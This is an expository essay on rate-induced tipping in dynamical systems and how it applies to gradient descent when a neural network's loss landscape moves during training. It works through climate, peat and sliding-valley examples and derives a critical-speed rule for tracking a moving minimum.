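# Rate-induced tipping when a loss landscape moves faster than training can track it

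## Stable states, moving loss landscapes and three ways to tip

Rate-induced tipping happens when a stable state moves too fast for a system to follow, and the system ends up somewhere else even though the stable state never disappears. The idea comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change over time according to a rule, and most work on it concerns the climate and ecosystems. Training a neural network also repeatedly changes a set of numbers according to a rule, and the quantity that training reduces can itself change during training. A network might therefore lose a good solution that still exists because training follows it too slowly.

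### Gradient descent, valleys and basins

A neural network turns an input into an output with the help of many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training loss is a single number for how badly the network does on some data, and the loss as a function of the parameters is the *loss landscape*. One can picture it as hilly ground, low where the network does well. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, repeats one small downhill step:

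$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of parameters after $t$ steps and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ points straight uphill, and its size is the steepness of the ground. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. As the steps shrink towards zero, the jerky path becomes a smooth curve, which mathematicians call *gradient flow*:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w)$$

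Gradient flow is much easier to reason about than gradient descent, and early in training it approximates gradient descent well. *Rod Flow* (2026) places the limit of this approximation where the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss at the current parameters) reaches $2/\eta$. Beyond that point, the steps can overshoot the valley floor, and the gradient starts to spike. Whether it moves in discrete steps or continuously, training is a dynamical system in the strict sense, as Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) remark in *Position*, a paper on forecasting time series.

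A landscape with a single parameter is enough for the rest of the vocabulary. Ding, Lavaei and Arcak (2019), in *Time-variation in online nonconvex optimization enables escaping from spurious local minima*, used this one:

$$f(y) = \tfrac{1}{4}y^4 + \tfrac{2}{3}y^3 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - 2y$$

Its slope factorises into $(y+2)(y+1)(y-1)$, so the ground is level at exactly three points: the floor of a shallow valley at −2, a hilltop at −1, and the floor of a deeper valley at 1. A ball that starts anywhere to the left of −1 rolls to −2, and a ball that starts anywhere to the right rolls to 1. (The ball has to roll as if through syrup. Gradient flow has no momentum and stops wherever the ground is level.)

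Each valley floor is a *local minimum*, a point lower than everything close to it. It is also an *attractor*, a state that the system approaches from all nearby starting points and then stays in. Some systems have attractors that are cycles or more complicated sets, but gradient flow always goes downhill, so it cannot circle back. The *basin* of a minimum is the set of all starting points that lead to it, and the *basin boundary* is the edge of that set. In the example the boundary is the hilltop. With millions of parameters it is a very high-dimensional ridge that still separates the basins.

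### What moves the landscape

All of this assumes a fixed loss landscape, as does much of the theory of training. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) points to the many problems where this assumption fails badly. The loss is an average over data, so when the data change, the loss changes at every setting of the parameters. A spam filter that keeps learning while spammers change their habits is training on a moving landscape. Relabeling the same inputs also moves the landscape, as does changing the objective, for instance by adding a penalty term or switching the network to another task.

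Sometimes the learner causes the loss landscape to move. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with the training of large language models. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions, so the data depend on its earlier states, whereas in language model training the data simply vary as training proceeds. This difference matters when applying tipping theory, which usually assumes that the path of change is set from outside. That assumption doesn't fully hold for a model that writes its own labels, because the model partly determines how its loss landscape moves.

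The loss $L(w,t)$ depends on time, and $m(t)$ is the position of one of its minima. We call $m(t)$ a *moving minimum* if it never vanishes or merges with another minimum. Ding and colleagues ensure this by requiring the curvature at the minimum to stay positive, and they prove that such a minimum follows a smooth path that cannot split or join another.

The *frozen landscape* at a given instant is the loss landscape held fixed as it is at that instant. Basins are defined only on a frozen landscape, because a point's basin depends on where a ball released there would eventually come to rest. Each instant has its own set of basins, and the landscape changes before the learner can come to rest in any of them.

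It also cannot sit exactly on the moving minimum. At the minimum the ground is level, so gradient flow stands still, and a moment later the minimum has gone on ahead. To travel along with it, the parameters have to be somewhere on the slope behind, where the gradient is steep enough to pull them forward at the right speed. The distance between the two is the *lag*. If $e = w - m(t)$ denotes the gap, then

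$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\nabla L(m+e,\,t) - \frac{dm}{dt}$$

The gradient term acts to close the gap, while the last term widens it. Ding and colleagues observe that this is again gradient flow, but on the frozen landscape plus a tilt proportional to the speed of the minimum. The tilt raises the surface ahead of the minimum and lowers it behind. The learner descends this tilted surface, which inspecting frozen landscapes one at a time will not reveal.

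The *drift* of the minimum is its speed, $dm/dt$. It equals the rate at which the outside condition changes multiplied by how far the minimum moves per unit of that change. A slow change in the data can therefore produce a fast drift if the position of the minimum is very sensitive to the data. Machine-learning papers often use "drift" for the change in the data alone, which can happen at a different speed.

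An optimiser can lag behind a moving minimum without tipping. *CAdam* (2024) introduced an optimiser and tested it on a minimum that jumped at intervals, one that moved at constant speed and one that swung back and forth. The losses were the absolute and the squared distance to the minimum. Both losses have a single valley, so an optimiser could trail far behind but had no other valley to fall into.

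### Bifurcation, noise and rate

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways an open system can abruptly leave a stable state, classified by cause. An open system here is one with an external input that varies.

In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, the stable state disappears. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the set of stable states. In the valley picture, the simplest one happens when the valley floor and the hilltop meet and disappear, leaving a plain slope. The ball then rolls away, however slowly the landscape changed, because no valley is left to hold it.

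*Noise-induced tipping* needs no change in the landscape. Random kicks push the ball around, and eventually a run of them carries it over the hill. In training, these kicks arise because each step in practice uses a gradient estimated from a small sample of the data.

In *rate-induced tipping*, the valley still has a floor and the hill stays in the same place relative to it, but the whole landscape slides sideways. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, explain this with the same ball. If the landscape slides slowly, the ball stays in the valley and moves with it, which is called *tracking*. If it slides fast, the hill passes under the ball before the ball has moved far, and the ball rolls down the other side. For this to happen, the landscape must slide far enough to put the ball's old resting place beyond the new hilltop, and faster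 than some critical rate. For systems that move in discrete steps, as gradient descent does, *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) defines tracking as eventually settling on the stable point of the final landscape.

One small climate model can tip in all three ways. It calculates the surface temperature of a planet's ocean from the balance between absorbed sunlight and emitted heat. A warmer planet has less ice, so it absorbs more sunlight. The model has a stable warm temperature and, some degrees lower, an unstable one that acts as the hilltop. Below the unstable temperature, the planet in the model cools without limit. Ashwin and colleagues first dimmed the sunlight steadily until the two temperatures merged and the warm state disappeared. When they instead held the sunlight constant and added random noise, the noise alone tipped the planet.

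For the rate-induced case, they shifted the planet's reflectivity smoothly from one setting to another, choosing the settings so that the stable and unstable temperatures never met. Calculating from the constants they list, the stable temperature rises from about 292 to 303 kelvin and the unstable one, which is the threshold, from about 281 to 294. The old stable temperature is therefore below the new threshold. When the parameter that scales the speed of the shift was 0.18 per year, the temperature dipped and then caught up with the warm state. At 0.19, it left the warm state permanently. Both runs passed through the same landscapes from start to end.

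Real systems can combine these mechanisms, as the same authors point out. Training a network will usually involve at least two, because its gradients are noisy and a change in the data can deform a valley as well as move it. If a network loses a good solution while its data are changing, that alone doesn't show that the rate of change caused it to tip.

### From peat to neural networks

Peat is the physical example that did most to establish the idea. In *Excitability in ramped systems*, Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues (2010) analysed a model in which soil microbes give off heat as they break down carbon, and work faster in warmer soil. At any fixed air temperature the model has exactly one stable state, in which the soil is about 8 °C warmer than the air. The warmer the air, the less carbon the soil holds in that state. If the air warms slowly, the microbes have time to use up the surplus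 carbon. If it warms quickly, the soil heats up while it still holds most of its old carbon, the microbes produce more heat than the air can carry off, and the soil temperature shoots up. Climate scientists call this the compost-bomb instability, and in the model it happens when the air warms by more than roughly 0.08 °C a year.

In a later version of the peat model, *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek, 2022) found that one summer heatwave could send the soil into a hot, smouldering state for more than a decade before it cooled again. Every starting point in that model leads back to the same stable state, so tipping means a very long delay in returning to it, with no basin boundary to cross. For a loss landscape with many minima, a ball crossing a hill between two valleys is a more natural picture to start from.

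The term "rate-induced tipping" belongs to climate science and ecology. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, who supply much of its rigorous theory, also mention nerve cells that fire only when a voltage rises quickly enough and prices that adjust toward a moving equilibrium, but their examples in *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2023) do not include machine learning. Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no paper that applies the term to neural network training, although such searches can easily miss one. Applying it to training proposes a correspondence that has to be tested case by case, by finding a minimum that persists and a failure that goes away when the same change happens more slowly.

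Most work that connects rate-induced tipping with machine learning is about forecasting. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, trained networks to forecast tipping in other systems, and *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) is also about forecasting. The closest use of the term for a learning system is a passing remark by Linkerhand and Gros (2012), in *Self-organized stochastic tipping in slow-fast dynamical systems*. They simulated a single model neuron that adjusts its own threshold and gain until its firing rates match a target distribution. At very high learning rates, the threshold followed the neuron's input almost instantly and the match broke down, which they called typical of a rate-induced transition. This is at most a resemblance to the tipping described here, because the neuron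 adapted too fast rather than failing to keep up with a moving loss landscape.

Researchers who study optimisation on drifting data use different terms for related ideas. *Adapt or Forget* (2026), on the widely used optimiser Adam, describes tracking lag and a trade-off between noise and drift. What Ding and colleagues call jumping is much closer to rate-induced tipping. They slid the two-valley curve back and forth as $f(x - b\sin t)$, started the parameter in the shallow valley, and let it follow gradient flow with the downhill speed divided by a constant $\alpha$. With $b = 5$, the parameter stayed with the shallow valley at $\alpha = 0.1$, ended up in the basin of the deeper one at $\alpha = 0.3$, and could follow neither at $\alpha = 0.8$.

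Both valleys existed throughout and kept their shapes. Rescaling time shows that tripling $\alpha$ here is equivalent to running the same slide three times as fast, so the mathematical form is that of rate-induced tipping. The only difference from the standard setting is that the slide never ends, whereas Wieczorek and colleagues prove their theorems for changes that eventually settle down. The tipping was welcome in this case, because Ding and colleagues were looking for conditions under which a moving landscape moves an optimiser out of a poor minimum and into the best one. They prove sufficient conditions for this.

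## When a stable state is lost because it moves too fast

The theory of rate-induced tipping separates the route of a change from its speed. Wieczorek and colleagues write the system as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, \Lambda(rt))$$

where $x$ is the state, $\Lambda$ runs through the outside conditions in the order in which they occur, and the rate $r$ sets how fast it does so. Doubling $r$ is like playing the same film at double speed: every condition still occurs, in the same order, for half as long. For a model in training, $x$ would be the parameters, $f$ the downhill direction $-\nabla L$, and $\Lambda$ whatever moves the loss landscape. The results in this section are theorems and simulations about rate-induced tipping itself, and several of the examples turn out to be gradient descent on a very simple loss.

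Tracking can mean two things. In the strict sense, the state always stays within a chosen distance of the moving stable state. In the looser sense, *end-point tracking*, the state can stray further as long as it eventually converges to the stable state for the final conditions. Wieczorek and colleagues build their theory on end-point tracking because it doesn't require choosing a distance. Since this definition refers to final conditions, their theory requires changes that eventually settle.

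### A valley that slides at constant speed

The standard example has a single variable:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\lambda)^2 - \mu, \qquad \mu > 0$$

With $\lambda$ held fixed, the right-hand side is zero at a stable state, $x = -\lambda - \sqrt{\mu}$, and an unstable one, $x = -\lambda + \sqrt{\mu}$. If $y = x + \lambda$ is the position relative to the landscape, the dynamics are gradient flow on the loss $L = \mu y - y^3/3$. This loss has a valley and, $2\sqrt{\mu}$ to the right of the valley floor, a hilltop beyond which the loss decreases without bound. Increasing $\lambda$ slides the whole landscape to the left without changing its shape.

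Now let $\lambda = rt$, so that the landscape slides at constant speed $r$. Since $dy/dt = dx/dt + r$,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 - \mu + r$$

The slide acts on the ball as a constant push towards the hill. Below $r = \mu$, the ball can still keep pace with the landscape at two places, $y = \pm\sqrt{\mu - r}$. The negative one is stable, and a ball there trails the valley floor by a fixed distance of $\sqrt{\mu} - \sqrt{\mu - r}$. As the speed rises, the two places approach each other, and at $r = \mu$ they meet at $y = 0$, halfway between the floor and the hilltop. The slope is steepest there, with a steepness of $\mu$, so the critical speed is the greatest speed at which the slope can pull the ball along.

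In a frame that moves with the landscape, this is an ordinary bifurcation, although the stable state and the hilltop both exist in the landscape frozen at any moment. Xie (2020), in *Rate-induced Critical Transitions*, simulated the example with $\mu = 1$, starting from $x = 0$. At $r = 0.0375$ the state settled close behind the moving stable state, and at $r = 1.05$ it crossed the moving hilltop and ran off to infinity. The second speed is just above critical, so the escape begins slowly, with the push exceeding the pull by only 0.05 at $y = 0$. Solving the equation shows that the state takes about 7 time units to run off. In that time the landscape slides more than 7 units, over three times the distance from floor to hilltop.

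### A slide that stops

Suppose instead that $\lambda$ rises from 0 and levels off at a total shift $\Delta$, still with $\mu = 1$. The ball's old resting place is $x = -1$, and the final hilltop is at $x = 1 - \Delta$. The old resting place is beyond the final hilltop only if $\Delta$ exceeds 2, or $2\sqrt{\mu}$ in general. This condition is called *basin instability*, meaning that the old stable state lies outside the basin of the shifted stable state.

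If $\Delta$ is less than 2, the ball cannot tip at any speed. The ball starts at $x = -1$, where its velocity is $(\lambda - 1)^2 - 1$. This is never positive while $\lambda$ is between 0 and 2, so the ball can never move to the right of its starting point and cannot reach the final hilltop, which is to the right of that point.

Above 2, the outcome depends on the speed. Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, use a ramp that starts gently, is fastest in the middle and levels off gently, given by $d\lambda/dt = \rho\lambda(\Delta - \lambda)$. Its peak speed is $\rho\Delta^2/4$. For this ramp the critical value is known exactly:

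$$\rho_c = \frac{4}{\Delta(\Delta - 2)}, \qquad \text{so the critical peak speed is } \frac{\Delta}{\Delta - 2}$$

| Total shift $\Delta$ | Critical peak speed |
|---|---|
| less than 2 | none (tracked at every speed) |
| 2.1 | 21 |
| 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| endless slide | 1 |

A shift barely longer than 2 has to be extremely fast to cause tipping, while a very long one needs to be only slightly faster than the endless slide's critical speed of 1. For shifts in between, the landscape can move faster than 1 for a while, and the ball falls behind but catches up when the ramp slows down. When Xie simulated a shift of 4 with the same kind of ramp, the ball kept up at a peak speed of 0.2 and tipped at 2.01, just above the border at 2. Ritchie and Sieber also derived an approximation for a general class of sliding systems, in which the critical peak speed again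 falls toward that of the endless slide as the ramp gets longer and gentler.

At exactly the critical rate, the ball's position relative to the landscape is $y = -1 + 2\lambda/\Delta$, which can be checked by substituting it into the equations. The ball leaves the valley floor as the slide begins, climbs as the landscape moves, and comes to rest on the hilltop as the slide ends. Here the hilltop is the *edge state*, the unstable state on the basin boundary that the critical trajectory approaches. With many parameters, the edge state is typically a saddle, like a mountain pass on the ridge between basins. It attracts states on the ridge and repels states off it.

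Wieczorek and colleagues use the edge state to define the critical rate. At that rate the solution converges to a state of the final system that is not an attractor, and at all other nearby rates it does not. To compute this rate, they replace time with a variable that runs from −1 to 1, and attach the frozen system before the change at −1 and the frozen system after it at 1. The old stable state and the edge state then become saddles of a single enlarged system, and a critical rate is a value of $r$ at which a path connects them. Standard numerical methods can find such paths. A cruder method is to simulate the change at many rates and narrow the range around the rate where the outcome switches.

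### How far, which way and for how long

Tipping in the sliding valley is possible only if the shift is large enough, and whether it then happens depends on the speed. Kiers (2019), in *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, illustrates the role of speed with a tablecloth. A slow pull carries the dishes along with the cloth, but a fast enough pull leaves them on the table. Distance also matters, although the example suggests that only speed does. If the cloth moves only five centimetres, nearly all the dishes will still be standing on it, however sharply someone pulls. Kiers's theorem on when maps tip includes a condition about size, that an earlier position of the stable state lies in the later basin of a different stable state.

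If the valley slides to the right instead, the push changes sign, and the two places where the ball can keep pace are at $y = \pm\sqrt{\mu + r}$. They move further apart as the speed increases. The push now presses the ball against the side of the valley that rises forever, so a shift to the right cannot dislodge it at any speed.

The outcome also depends on how long the landscape stays away. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and the valley jumps 4 units to the left, stays there briefly and jumps back. During the pause the hilltop is at $x = -3$, and the ball, left behind at $x = -1$, rolls to the right. The hilltop returns to $x = 1$ when the landscape jumps back, and the ball needs $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{4}{3}$, or about 0.14 time units, to reach that point. The ball rolls back to where it began if the pause is shorter than this and is lost if it is longer. Speeding up a smooth pulse also shortens it,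 so a pulse with steep enough sides is tracked when it is slow, tips the ball when it is faster, and is tracked again when it is very fast. Such a pulse therefore has at least two critical rates.

Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, gives an exact formula for this kind of accumulated exposure. The model describes a population that grows when it is above a threshold and shrinks when it is below, with a threshold that changes over time. The population dies out if and only if a certain integral over the threshold's whole history exceeds a number fixed by the starting population. In one run, the threshold rose from near 0.1 to 0.9 of the maximum population, with the rise centred on time 1. A population that started at 0.2 was above the threshold at first, but the threshold overtook it, and it was extinct by about time 2.9. The stable state at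 the maximum population did not move. The threshold's motion was enough to cause extinction because tipping depends on how the stable state and its boundary, here the threshold, move relative to the system's state.

This is why the main theorem of Wieczorek and colleagues guarantees tipping only for some timing of a path. If the stable state at some moment crosses a later position of the boundary, the system can be made to tip with the conditions in the same order, but some stretches may have to go by faster and others more slowly. Kiers's proof for discrete-time systems shows how to choose the timing. The conditions change slowly until the system has settled close to the stable state at the earlier moment, then quickly until the later moment, when this position lies in another basin, and then slowly again so that the system settles into that basin's stable state. Raising the overall rate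 is enough if the *starting* state lies in the final basin of a different stable state, since Kiers notes that continuous-time systems then tip at every sufficiently high rate. The pulse does not meet this condition because its starting and final landscapes are identical.

### What counts as slow

A matching theorem covers slow change. If the stable state persists along the whole path, then for any distance, however small, there is a positive rate below which the system stays within that distance of the stable state throughout and converges to it at the end. Wieczorek and colleagues prove this for systems with any number of variables, assuming that the change dies away exponentially. The stable state must also pull the system back firmly from small displacements in every direction, including at the end, which for a loss landscape means positive curvature in every direction at the minimum.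 Large networks usually have directions in which the loss is almost or entirely flat, and the theorem does not cover minima with entirely flat directions. It also does not give a value for the safe rate.

It is tempting to supply one by comparing the pace of the outside change with the time the system needs to recover from a disturbance. That comparison can go badly wrong. Put a factor $k$ into the example:

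$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x + k\lambda)^2 - 1$$

Close to the stable state, a small disturbance halves in about 0.35 time units, whatever the value of $k$. But the valley now moves $k$ units for each unit of $\lambda$, so the endless slide tips the ball as soon as $\lambda$ changes faster than $1/k$. With $k = 100$, the ball tips even if $\lambda$ takes almost 100 time units to change by one unit. Wieczorek and colleagues make the general point that the speed of recovery should be compared with the speed of the stable state itself.

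### One parameter and many

For systems with one variable, Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek proved in 2017 that a path cannot cause tipping at any rate if it is *forward basin stable*. As Kiers states the condition, at every moment the current basin must contain all earlier positions of the stable state, together with any points that those positions approach. The theorem applies to continuous-time systems whose conditions settle at both ends and whose stable state persists throughout. The condition has to be checked along the whole path. In the pulse, the first and last landscapes are the same, but the ball's old position is outside the basin during the pause.

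On a line, a state inside the basin always moves toward the stable state, so it can never leave the stretch that the stable state has already covered. If that whole stretch always lies inside the basin, the state does too.

The argument fails with two or more variables, because the system can take an indirect path to the stable state. Wieczorek and colleagues point to two-dimensional systems that tip even though they are forward basin stable, and Xie found the same numerically. Xie concludes that crossing a later position of the boundary is necessary and sufficient for tipping to be possible with one variable, but only sufficient with more.

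Under gradient flow, too, the distance to the minimum can grow for a while, even though the flow always moves downhill. In a bent two-dimensional valley, for example, a ball released at the minimum's old position first swings out to one side. If the landscape shifts again during that swing, the ball can end up in a neighbouring basin, even though every old position of the minimum lies in the basin of the current one. An instantaneous shift would leave the ball at one of those old positions, from which it would return to the minimum. Tipping therefore happens only at intermediate speeds in this example, and testing only a very slow and a very fast version of the change would miss it.

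This matters for neural networks, which have millions of parameters. One can take a solution from before a change in the data, train it on the new data held fixed, and see whether it reaches the solution that continues the old one. If it ends up in another basin, tipping was possible, but reaching the continued solution doesn't rule tipping out, because some slower version of the same change might still have caused it on the way.

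A stronger condition, called *forward inflowing stability*, rules out tipping in any number of dimensions. Kiers proves this for discrete time, and earlier work had proved it for continuous time. The condition requires a region around the stable state that the frozen system keeps every point inside from leaving at every moment. The region may only expand over time, and at the end it must lie entirely in the final basin. For gradient flow, points stay inside if the loss always slopes down into the region along its whole boundary. One can draw and check such a boundary in a two-dimensional model, but nobody can check every point on it in a million dimensions.

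More dimensions also allow a milder form of tipping. Just below the critical rate, the state approaches the edge state and leaves it on one side, and just above the critical rate it leaves on the other. Wieczorek and colleagues call the tipping *irreversible* if the two sides lead to different stable states and *reversible* if both lead back to the same one. Tipping in the sliding valley is irreversible in the sense that the ball never returns, although their classification strictly requires a second attractor for it to go to. Tipping is reversible in a ring-shaped valley around a central hill, with its lowest point on one side and a pass on the opposite side. A ball near the pass can roll clockwise or anticlockwise to the same minimum, and tipping across the pass switches it from one route to the other. In training, the final loss would be the same in both cases, and the detour would show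 only in the parameters or the loss recorded along the way. The peat soil that smoulders for over a decade before it cools takes a related detour, but without a sharp boundary.

### Noise blurs the critical rate

Ritchie and Sieber added random kicks of constant average strength to the sliding valley. The valley shifted by a total of 6, for which the critical peak speed without noise is 1.5. They simulated many runs for each combination of ramp speed and noise level, and the share that escaped over the hill rose with both. At the highest noise level, with the ramp at exactly its critical rate, about 70% of the runs escaped.

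At that noise level, the usual formula for noise-induced escape gives a ball in a stationary valley only about 4 chances in 10,000 of escaping per time unit. Movement makes escape much easier because the lagging ball has less height left to climb. In the frame moving with a valley that slides at steady speed $r$, the barrier height is $\tfrac{4}{3}(1-r)^{3/2}$, so at three quarters of the critical speed only an eighth of the original barrier remains. The escape rate depends exponentially on this height, so a slide and a noise level that are each safe alone can together make escape likely.

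Close to the critical rate, at a peak speed of 1.44, a noiseless ball still tracks the valley, but midway through the ramp it is so far up the slope that small disturbances temporarily grow instead of shrinking. This does not happen at a peak speed of 1.26. A run that would recover if undisturbed can therefore be very easy to knock off course for a while.

With noise, the probability of tipping increases with speed, and no single rate divides tracking from tipping. We can expect the same in training, but the formulas do not carry over directly because the strength of gradient noise varies with the parameters, while Ritchie and Sieber kept their noise constant.

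### Discrete steps can jump the boundary

Gradient descent moves in steps, and the landscape is fixed during each one. Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a *map*, and Kiers worked out which parts of the theory still apply to maps. The system still always tracks a stable state that moves slowly enough, but the one-dimensional guarantee no longer holds.

Kiers's counterexample is the map $x_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{4}(u^2 - u) + \lambda$, with $u = x_n - \lambda$. This is gradient descent with learning rate 1 on the loss $\tfrac{5}{8}u^2 - \tfrac{1}{12}u^3$, which has a local minimum at $u = 0$ and a local maximum at $u = 5$. At the rate that Kiers tests, the landscape shifts 3 units to the right for a single step and then returns. The iterate starts at $x = 0$, where the shifted loss is so steep that one step carries it to 6, past the shifted minimum at 3. When the landscape returns, the iterate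 is beyond the maximum at 5. The next step takes it to 7.5, and it then diverges to infinity.

Every position of the minimum, from 0 to 3, was inside its basin at every moment, so the path was forward basin stable. Gradient flow on the same landscape would have tracked the minimum at any speed, because it cannot overshoot in one dimension. The failure came from overshooting, and it persists at all higher rates because a change in a map cannot last less than one step. The continuous pulse, by contrast, became harmless when it was short enough.

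Steps can also alter the outcome without overshooting. In another of Kiers's examples, two valleys move to the right and then partly back, and a ball starts in the right-hand one. In the continuous system, the ball tracks its valley. Kiers then derived a map from this system by holding the landscape fixed for one time unit at a time, letting the ball roll continuously during that unit, and then updating the landscape. With the same path and rate, the ball ended up in the other valley, because the map kept the landscape at its furthest displacement for a whole time unit, long enough for the ball to roll down the wrong side. How often the landscape updates can therefore determine whether a system tracks or tips. Anyone who trains a model on data that arrive in batches chooses how often the landscape updates, if only implicitly.

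### When the border is a fractal

In the simplest examples, one critical rate separates tracking from tipping. The pulse has at least two critical rates, and *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* describes systems with infinitely many.

The cause is the shape of the basin boundary. In some systems the boundary is a fractal, and the basins interleave at every scale. If the final landscape has a boundary like this, and the old stable state lies outside the final basin, the trajectory can arrive in the region where the basins interleave. There it moves chaotically for a while before settling in one of them. A slight change in the rate shifts the point of arrival slightly, the chaotic motion magnifies the difference, and the outcome can flip. As the rate increases, the system switches repeatedly between tracking and tipping.

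A one-dimensional piecewise-linear map tracked its moving stable state at all rates up to about 0.771 and tipped at all rates above about 1.073. Between these values, tracking and tipping were mixed at every scale, and two rates near 0.962 that differed by only a billionth led to different outcomes. The same pattern appeared in the two-dimensional Hénon map and in a damped pendulum under a periodic force that grew stronger. The mixing disappeared in the Hénon map when its final basin had a smooth boundary.

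The fractal co-dimension measures how bad the mixing is, and in all three systems it was the same for the critical rates as for the basin boundary. In the Hénon map it was about 0.34, so halving the share of rates whose outcome is uncertain requires specifying the rate roughly 7.5 times as precisely. Even without noise, measuring the rate more accurately improves prediction only slowly in such a system.

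Gradient flow cannot produce a fractal border this way, because on a frozen landscape it always moves downhill and so cannot be chaotic. Gradient descent can be chaotic if its steps are large enough. For example, the map made of straight pieces can be rewritten, in the same way as Kiers's example, as gradient descent with learning rate 1 on a loss curved sharply enough for single steps to overshoot.

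## The critical speed for gradient descent on a moving landscape

For the sliding valley $L = \mu y - y^3/3$, the critical speed of an endless slide is $\mu$, the maximum steepness between the valley floor and the hilltop. The same rule holds for gradient flow on any one-parameter loss landscape that slides without changing shape, with the steepness multiplied by the learning rate. This result about rate-induced tipping takes only a few lines of algebra to derive.

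### Lag and tipping on a landscape of fixed shape

Let a fixed curve $F$, with a minimum at 0, slide to the right at speed $v$, so that the loss at time $t$ is $F(w - vt)$. Gradient flow with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameter at velocity $-\eta F'(w - vt)$. If $y = w - vt$ is the position relative to the minimum, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\eta F'(y) - v$$

The parameter falls behind and climbs the left wall of the valley. There the gradient pulls it forward at $\eta$ times the restoring slope, and the gap stops growing where this pull equals $v$. Such a place exists only if

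$$v \le v_c = \eta\, S_{\max}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the largest restoring slope between the minimum and the basin boundary behind it. At higher speeds no part of the wall is steep enough, and the gap keeps growing until the boundary has passed under the parameter, provided that the slide lasts long enough.

In a quadratic bowl, $F = \tfrac{1}{2}ky^2$, the slope $ky$ grows without limit, so no speed causes tipping. The parameter settles at a distance $v/(\eta k)$ behind the minimum, but this lag can still raise the loss considerably. With $k = 2$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $v = 1$, the parameter trails by 5 units and its loss is 25 above the minimum. Doubling the speed doubles the lag and quadruples the excess loss.

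The absolute distance $|y|$ has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the parameter falls further and further behind if the minimum moves faster than $\eta$. But it catches up whenever the minimum stops, since there is no boundary to cross. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen length, has a similar effect on a bowl because it caps the parameter's speed, and so how fast it can follow a minimum.

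Evolutionary biologists use models of the same mathematical form. A population's average trait corresponds to the parameter, the best trait for the current climate to the moving minimum, and natural selection to the restoring slope. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* reports that when selection does not keep strengthening with distance from the optimum, there are tipping points beyond which the gap between the average trait and the optimum grows without bound and the population dies out.

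Wieczorek and colleagues compare the speed of the stable state with the recovery rate, which for gradient descent is $\eta$ times the curvature at the minimum. This rate is enough to calculate a small lag, but not the critical speed, which depends on the shape of the whole wall. For example, a valley has a critical speed and a bowl does not, even if they have the same curvature at the minimum.

With many parameters, $v$ is a vector, and a tracked state is a local minimum of the tilted landscape $F(y) + v \cdot y/\eta$. As the speed rises in a given direction, this state moves away from the true minimum, and it typically disappears where the curvature in some direction first falls to zero. The critical speed is $\eta$ times the length of the gradient at that point, which with one parameter is the steepest point of the wall. A minimum can therefore be easier to lose when it drifts in some directions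 than in others. Even below the critical speed, if the landscape starts moving abruptly, the parameters can swing sideways into a different basin.

### Four runs on the two-valley curve

The curve of Ding and colleagues has the slope $F'(y) = (y+2)(y+1)(y-1)$, with a poor minimum at −2, a hilltop at −1 and the global minimum at 1. The wall between each minimum and the hilltop is steepest where the derivative of the slope, $3y^2 + 4y - 1$, is zero. This happens at $y \approx -1.549$ in the poor valley, where the steepness is about 0.631, and at $y \approx 0.215$ in the better valley, where it is about 2.113.

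The landscape slides as $b\sin t$, so its top speed is $b$. The learning rate is $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that Ding and colleagues call inertia. In their discrete procedure, an optimiser at each time step minimises the current loss plus a penalty proportional to $\alpha$ and to the squared distance from its previous solution. They prove that as the time steps shrink, this procedure converges to gradient flow with the downhill speed divided by $\alpha$.

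By the critical-speed rule, a valley keeps hold of the parameter if $b \le S_{\max}/\alpha$, or $\alpha b \le S_{\max}$.

| $\alpha$ | $b$ | $\alpha b$ | Poor valley (limit 0.631) | Better valley (limit 2.113) | Outcome of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | holds | holds | stayed with the poor minimum |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | loses | holds | tipped into the better valley |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | loses | holds | tipped into the better valley |
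| 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 | loses | loses | followed neither minimum |

The rule sorts all four runs correctly. Ding and colleagues report the runs but not the limits, which come from applying the rule to their curve.

One half of the rule follows from one of their theorems. Suppose that the restoring slope at every distance $e$ up to $r$ is at least $c\,e$. If the parameter starts within $r$ of the minimum and the minimum never moves faster than $cr/\alpha$, then the parameter stays within $r$, and its lag eventually settles to at most $\alpha/c$ times the minimum's top speed. On this curve, the best choices of $r$ are 0.451 for the poor valley and 0.785 for the better one. They give $cr = 0.631$ and $cr = 2.113$, which are exactly the two steepest slopes, so a parameter that starts within $r$ of either minimum is certain to track it if the minimum always moves slower than that valley's steepest slope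 divided by $\alpha$.

Tipping is not certain above these limits, because the rule treats the push as constant, while the landscape reaches its top speed only for an instant. Approximating the slope near its steepest point and the speed near its peak by parabolas gives a correction that raises the poor valley's limit from 0.631 to about 0.67 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and to about 0.74 when $\alpha = 0.3$. As in the approximation of Ritchie and Sieber, the correction shrinks as the speed changes more gradually. None of the four runs falls between the simple limit and the corrected one.

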